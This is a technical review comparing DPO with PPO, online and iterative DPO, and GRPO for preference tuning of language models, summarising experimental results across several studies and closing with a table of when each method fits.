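Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task whose true reward they knew. GPT-2-large had to continue the opening of a film review so that the review was positive. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also scored the finished models. They did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and some simpler methods, varying how closely each run kept the model to the reference model it started from. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference model.

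DPO even outperformed a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores, which were the true reward, so an inaccurate reward model can't explain the result. In theory the two methods have the same optimal policy, so PPO must have failed to find it. The experiment is good evidence that DPO is easier to get right, but weak evidence about what well-tuned PPO can achieve.

The next task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with the human-written one in the dataset. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most likely token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's held up better.

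People also compared DPO and PPO summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked to judge both concision and information, but only 47% when asked just about the important information. The researchers used the first prompt for their main results because it produced judgments closer to people's.

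The researchers also tested the same two models on news articles to see how well the methods worked on unfamiliar text. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, while PPO's did so 26% of the time. PPO was trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts, but this gave it no visible advantage on news.

The last task used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, about 170,000 dialogues with an assistant, and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. This experiment had no working PPO baseline because the researchers found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the untuned Pythia model. Instead, they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, in which a model writes 128 answers and a learned reward model picks one. DPO did about as well or better, and it was the only method that improved on the dataset's preferred answers with a reasonable amount of computation.

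Best-of-128 is a demanding baseline, but it doesn't change the model, so it can't show how good a policy PPO would have produced. The models tested had at most 6 billion parameters, and most of the evaluations used GPT-4 as the judge. Rafailov and colleagues listed scaling to larger models and generalisation to new inputs as open questions.

### How much depends on tuning PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* how easily PPO can go wrong. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed its tests. After SFT, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems, but PPO with a batch size of 64 cut this to 18.0%.

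Three changes then raised it to 44.4%. Rescaling the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen added the rest. The first setting alone would have suggested that PPO harms a model.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with both PPO and DPO on HH-RLHF, the dataset for which the 2023 study lacked a PPO baseline. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answer won 42% of comparisons, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. Even PPO with the small batches scored higher than DPO (0.706 against 0.611) on a reward model that the researchers used only for evaluation, so careful tuning was less important for dialogue than for code.

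### The same data for both methods

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful comparison of the two methods on equal terms. Every run started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released model already trained with SFT. For each of five preference datasets, DPO trained the model directly on the pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. The table gives average scores over tests of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before preference tuning, the model scored 56.8.

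| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. Its lead was larger in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it did 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematical problems, which may explain why they did better on those problems.

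The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. DPO models trained on the best dataset scored 6.3 points higher than those trained on the worst, a gap about nine times PPO's average lead over DPO. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, PPO led by 1.2 points, as large a lead as on any of the others. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) nevertheless cites this study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good.

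### Which preference data help DPO

Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO on a wider range of 14 datasets and found that size was a poor guide to quality. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, gave an average score of 58.0, while the full HH-RLHF dataset, with 158,530 pairs, gave 58.1. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback rate qualities such as helpfulness separately, and averaging these ratings worked better than asking for one overall judgement. Training on human votes from the 2024 Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The researchers suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

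None of the datasets changed the factual-knowledge score by more than about a point, while the best ones raised truthfulness and instruction following by more than 8 points. This fits the idea that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that preference tuning changes how the model uses it.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also found that a smaller dataset can outperform larger individual ones. It scored the pairs in several public DPO datasets for quality and combined the better pairs to make the smaller dataset.

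But which half of a pair matters more? Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that it was the preferred answer. They first worked out what policy DPO would ideally learn from a given dataset. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred answers to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, the DPO loss is lowest for

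$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An answer therefore gains probability if it is more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones.

In the example with answers A, B and C, the reference model writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the rejected answers also come from this model, and the preferred answers are A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the ideal policy copies the distribution of preferred answers. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve. But with the more usual $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy writes C 99.98% of the time, so it does better than the preferred answers on average. The limit is therefore less strict than Pan and colleagues suggest, but the formula still doesn't favour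 a good answer that never appears among the preferred ones.

The experiments started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. A separate reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and the researchers built pairs from answers of different ranks. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. With UltraFeedback prompts and the worst answer always rejected, changing the preferred answer from second-worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best answer always preferred, changing the rejected answer from second-best to worst raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

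More surprisingly, SFT on the best answers alone reached 35.8%, so almost all of DPO's gain on this benchmark could have come from imitating good answers. The rejected answers seem to have helped on TruthfulQA, where DPO scored 62.2% and SFT 57.1%. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, every DPO model did worse at following explicit instructions than the model it started from.

These results also depend on how one reward model scores answers, and its scoring may resemble that of AlpacaEval's judge. Ivison and colleagues had found that the reliability of the judgements mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the answers. The two findings are compatible, because a more reliable judge picks better answers as the preferred ones.

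### Better reward models bring smaller gains than expected

In PPO, the labels affect the policy only through the reward model, so a better reward model should produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues tested this by replacing their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. When each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the larger one raised benchmark scores by 10.3 points over the SFT model and the smaller one by 5.8. But using the larger model in PPO raised the policy's overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

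Most of that gain came from mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. A third reward model, trained on a mixture of datasets, scored highest on RewardBench but produced a slightly worse policy than the original did. A reward model's benchmark score therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful the model will be in training.

Large reward models were more useful when PPO was trained on prompts like those in the test. PPO doesn't need labels for its prompts, so the researchers could use questions from GSM8K's training set. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy to 62%, from 46% for the SFT model. PPO benefited less from unfamiliar prompts when the reward model was weaker. Mixing in extra mathematics and coding prompts did not improve overall performance.

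### Why fresh answers help

PPO trains on answers the current policy has just generated, whereas ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated this difference by using IPO's loss for both kinds of training. Their policies had 770 million parameters, and a preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human labellers.

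In offline training, the policy learned from a fixed set of pairs that the large model had labelled. In online training, a smaller preference model first learned from those same pairs, then judged new answers from the policy. The online version therefore had no extra information from the simulated humans. It still did better at the same distance from the reference model, and its best result was higher on all four tasks, though only slightly on two of them.

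The researchers then tested whether online training did better because it covers a wider range of answers. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Keeping the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. With the pairs shuffled, the policy did little better than ordinary offline training on three tasks, though it came close to online training on the fourth. The wider range of answers was therefore not enough to explain the advantage. The policy needed to learn from each answer around the time when it was likely to write it, although a little shuffling did no harm.

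Tang and colleagues also tested whether the answers in fixed datasets are too poor. They had a policy that had finished online training write both answers in every pair, then trained a new policy offline on these pairs. The new policy improved only slightly on its SFT starting point. A likely reason is that the loss only compares the two answers, so when both are good, it doesn't reward the policy for making both more likely. Pairs whose answers resembled the starting model's own worked better.

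This helps explain why Pan and colleagues found that good preferred answers matter. In their experiments, the preferred answers were better than the rejected ones, so training on the comparisons favored better answers.

The offline policies identified the preferred answer in a fixed pair with 60% to 70% accuracy, compared with about 50% or less for the online policies, but the online policies wrote better answers. Tang and colleagues also found that larger policies and a different type of loss did not close this gap in answer quality, although all their models were small by current standards.

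### Iterative and online DPO

DPO can also learn from fresh answers, because its loss doesn't depend on who wrote them. The usual procedure is as follows.

1. Train a reward model on human preference pairs, or choose another labeller.
2. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt in a batch.
3. Let the labeller pick the best and the worst answer, and make them a preference pair.
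4. Update the policy with the DPO loss, then return to the second step.

In iterative DPO, the policy trains on a large batch of pairs before generating new ones, and training may take only three or four rounds. Online DPO collects new answers after every update. Neither needs a critic, unlike PPO, but both are less simple than standard DPO because they need a fast labeller and a policy that keeps generating text.

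Iterative DPO may take a few rounds to outperform ordinary DPO. In the Pythia experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it won 41.2% of comparisons after one round and 61.8% after two, and it overtook ordinary DPO in the third. Each round used only a third of the prompts, which partly explains the slow start. Iterative DPO took 2.67 hours, about three times as long as ordinary DPO.

Xu and colleagues saw a larger effect in safety training, where the preference data differed greatly from what their Llama 2 model would write. After ordinary DPO, only 55.4% of the model's answers were safe. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO, which trains on new answers from the model, raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5%, and its answers were considerably more helpful than those from iterative DPO.

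*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the study that most clearly separates the effect of sampling from the effect of the algorithm. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score in place of a critic. A program checked the answers to mathematical problems, and an existing reward model scored chat answers.

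For DPO, the researchers varied how often they gave the latest weights to the model that wrote the answers. In offline DPO they never did, so all answers came from the starting model. They trained separate models for mathematics and chat. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4-family models.

| Training method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
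|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

The same checker or reward model supplied the labels throughout, so the weakness of offline DPO comes from its outdated answers. Refreshing them raised scores by 5 points on Math500, 30 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. GRPO and online DPO were about equal in mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the chat benchmarks. In this experiment, using fresh answers mattered much more than the choice of loss.

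The answers didn't have to come from the very latest version of the model, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding about mild shuffling. In mathematics, updating the model that generated the answers only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, but the same interval made training unstable for chat. Longer intervals let many machines generate and label answers in parallel without waiting for the next update.

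The study used only one starting model, and some of the chat gains may reflect the reward model's bias toward long answers. Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly, and in mathematics the answers could become very short if the reference model stayed fixed.

Sampling new answers doesn't help if they all share the same fault. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that online preference tuning still depends on what the model writes, so it can't by itself bring out behaviour the model rarely shows. GRPO has the same limitation, because if every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same score and the algorithm learns nothing from them. In their DPO runs, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems where every sampled answer was wrong, because a pair needs a correct answer.

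Online DPO can even lose the contribution of its rejected answers. Pan and colleagues studied a version in which the preferred answers stay fixed and the policy writes only the rejected ones. When training begins, every pair has a weight of one half, so the gradient is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

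The second average is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some has to lower others. Only the first average remains, which is the gradient of SFT on the preferred answers. Later in training, the weights change and a term appears that penalises drift from the reference model. In the paper's experiments, this version of online DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval with UltraFeedback prompts, and plain SFT on the same preferred answers scored 35.8%. The policy needs to write both answers to get the benefit of online training.

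### Code and mathematics

DPO's worst results came from programming. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, Xu and colleagues let each model write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. Their 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO it solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless fragments.

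These experiments do not test how well the methods learn human preferences. PPO received its reward directly from automatic tests, without a learned reward model. The ordinary DPO run learned from correct and incorrect programs from the dataset that the model had not written. PPO's advantage also varied with model size. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% of introductory APPS problems after SFT and 29.4% after PPO.

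Iterative DPO also did no better than SFT on APPS, even though the tests labelled the model's own programs almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that DPO struggles with hard tasks. But a year later, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO trained a model in mathematics as well as GRPO did, using labels from a similar automatic check.

This may be partly because, when the model had written no correct program for an APPS problem, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, which reintroduced text unlike the model's own. They also refreshed the answers less often. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither explanation is certain, but DPO's failure on code no longer looks like a general limit of its loss.

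### DPO in released models

In his textbook, Lambert credits Zephyr-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, with starting DPO's spread in October 2023. His other examples of models that used DPO or a variant include Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron-4 340B, which is far larger than any model in the 2023 experiments. According to Ivison and colleagues, Mixtral-Instruct also used DPO. Lambert concludes from the published comparisons that DPO is "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. He thinks developers use it anyway because it is simple and lets them test changes to their data quickly.

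Language models often supply the labels in such recipes, and for UltraFeedback, the best dataset in Ivison and colleagues' comparison, they also wrote the answers. Labels from these models reflect human preferences only indirectly, through what the models had already learned from people.

DPO usually comes after SFT, and recent open recipes add reinforcement learning after DPO. Olmo 3 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Tülu 3 also combined DPO with this kind of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO on a large scale, with checkable rewards for reasoning, and also trained on tasks that have no single correct answer. Reinforcement learning has thus taken over most clearly in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where a program can easily judge new answers and no one needs to collect preferences.

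DPO is also used to train agents that carry out long tasks. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers chose DPO to avoid the high cost of online reinforcement learning. After SFT, the model made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them for consistency, correctness and overall quality. The developers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. This is still offline DPO, but it uses answers that the model itself generated at the start of training, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs.

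Much less is public about closed models. Xu and colleagues report that ChatGPT in 2022 and Claude in 2023 were trained using PPO with a learned reward model. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, Anthropic's pipeline for the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet also included a reward model and reinforcement learning, but it produced a research model. These accounts show that developers of closed models have used reinforcement learning on preferences, but they don't establish whether current models also go through a DPO stage.

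Lambert expects the success of reasoning models to bring more investment in reinforcement learning, including for preference tuning. DPO's simplicity saves less work for developers who already have the software to sample and score answers at scale, though it still saves considerable work for teams without it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that PPO training costs four to eight times as much as training with simpler methods, and recommends SimPO as a default for people with moderate computing power.

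### When each method is the better choice

| Situation | Better choice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of good preference pairs and little computing power | Ordinary DPO | On the same data, PPO led by 0.7 points on average (Ivison and colleagues) |
| Preference pairs unlike anything the model would write | SFT on the preferred answers before DPO, or new pairs from the model's own answers | Both made Llama 2 much safer (Xu and colleagues) |
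| A reliable automatic labeller and enough computing power to keep sampling | Online DPO or GRPO | Both did much better than offline DPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) |
| Mathematical problems with checkable answers | Online DPO or GRPO | Nearly equal accuracy (Lanchantin and colleagues) |
| Programming problems with automatic tests | PPO with large batches, for larger models | PPO improved the 34-billion-parameter model, and DPO made it worse (Xu and colleagues) |
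| A strong reward model and many unlabelled prompts from the target task | PPO | GSM8K accuracy rose from 46% to 62% (Ivison and colleagues) |
| Very noisy preference labels | Ordinary DPO rather than iterative DPO | Iterative DPO collapsed when 45% of labels were wrong (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Quick comparisons of preference datasets | Ordinary DPO | Simple, repeatable runs (Lambert) |
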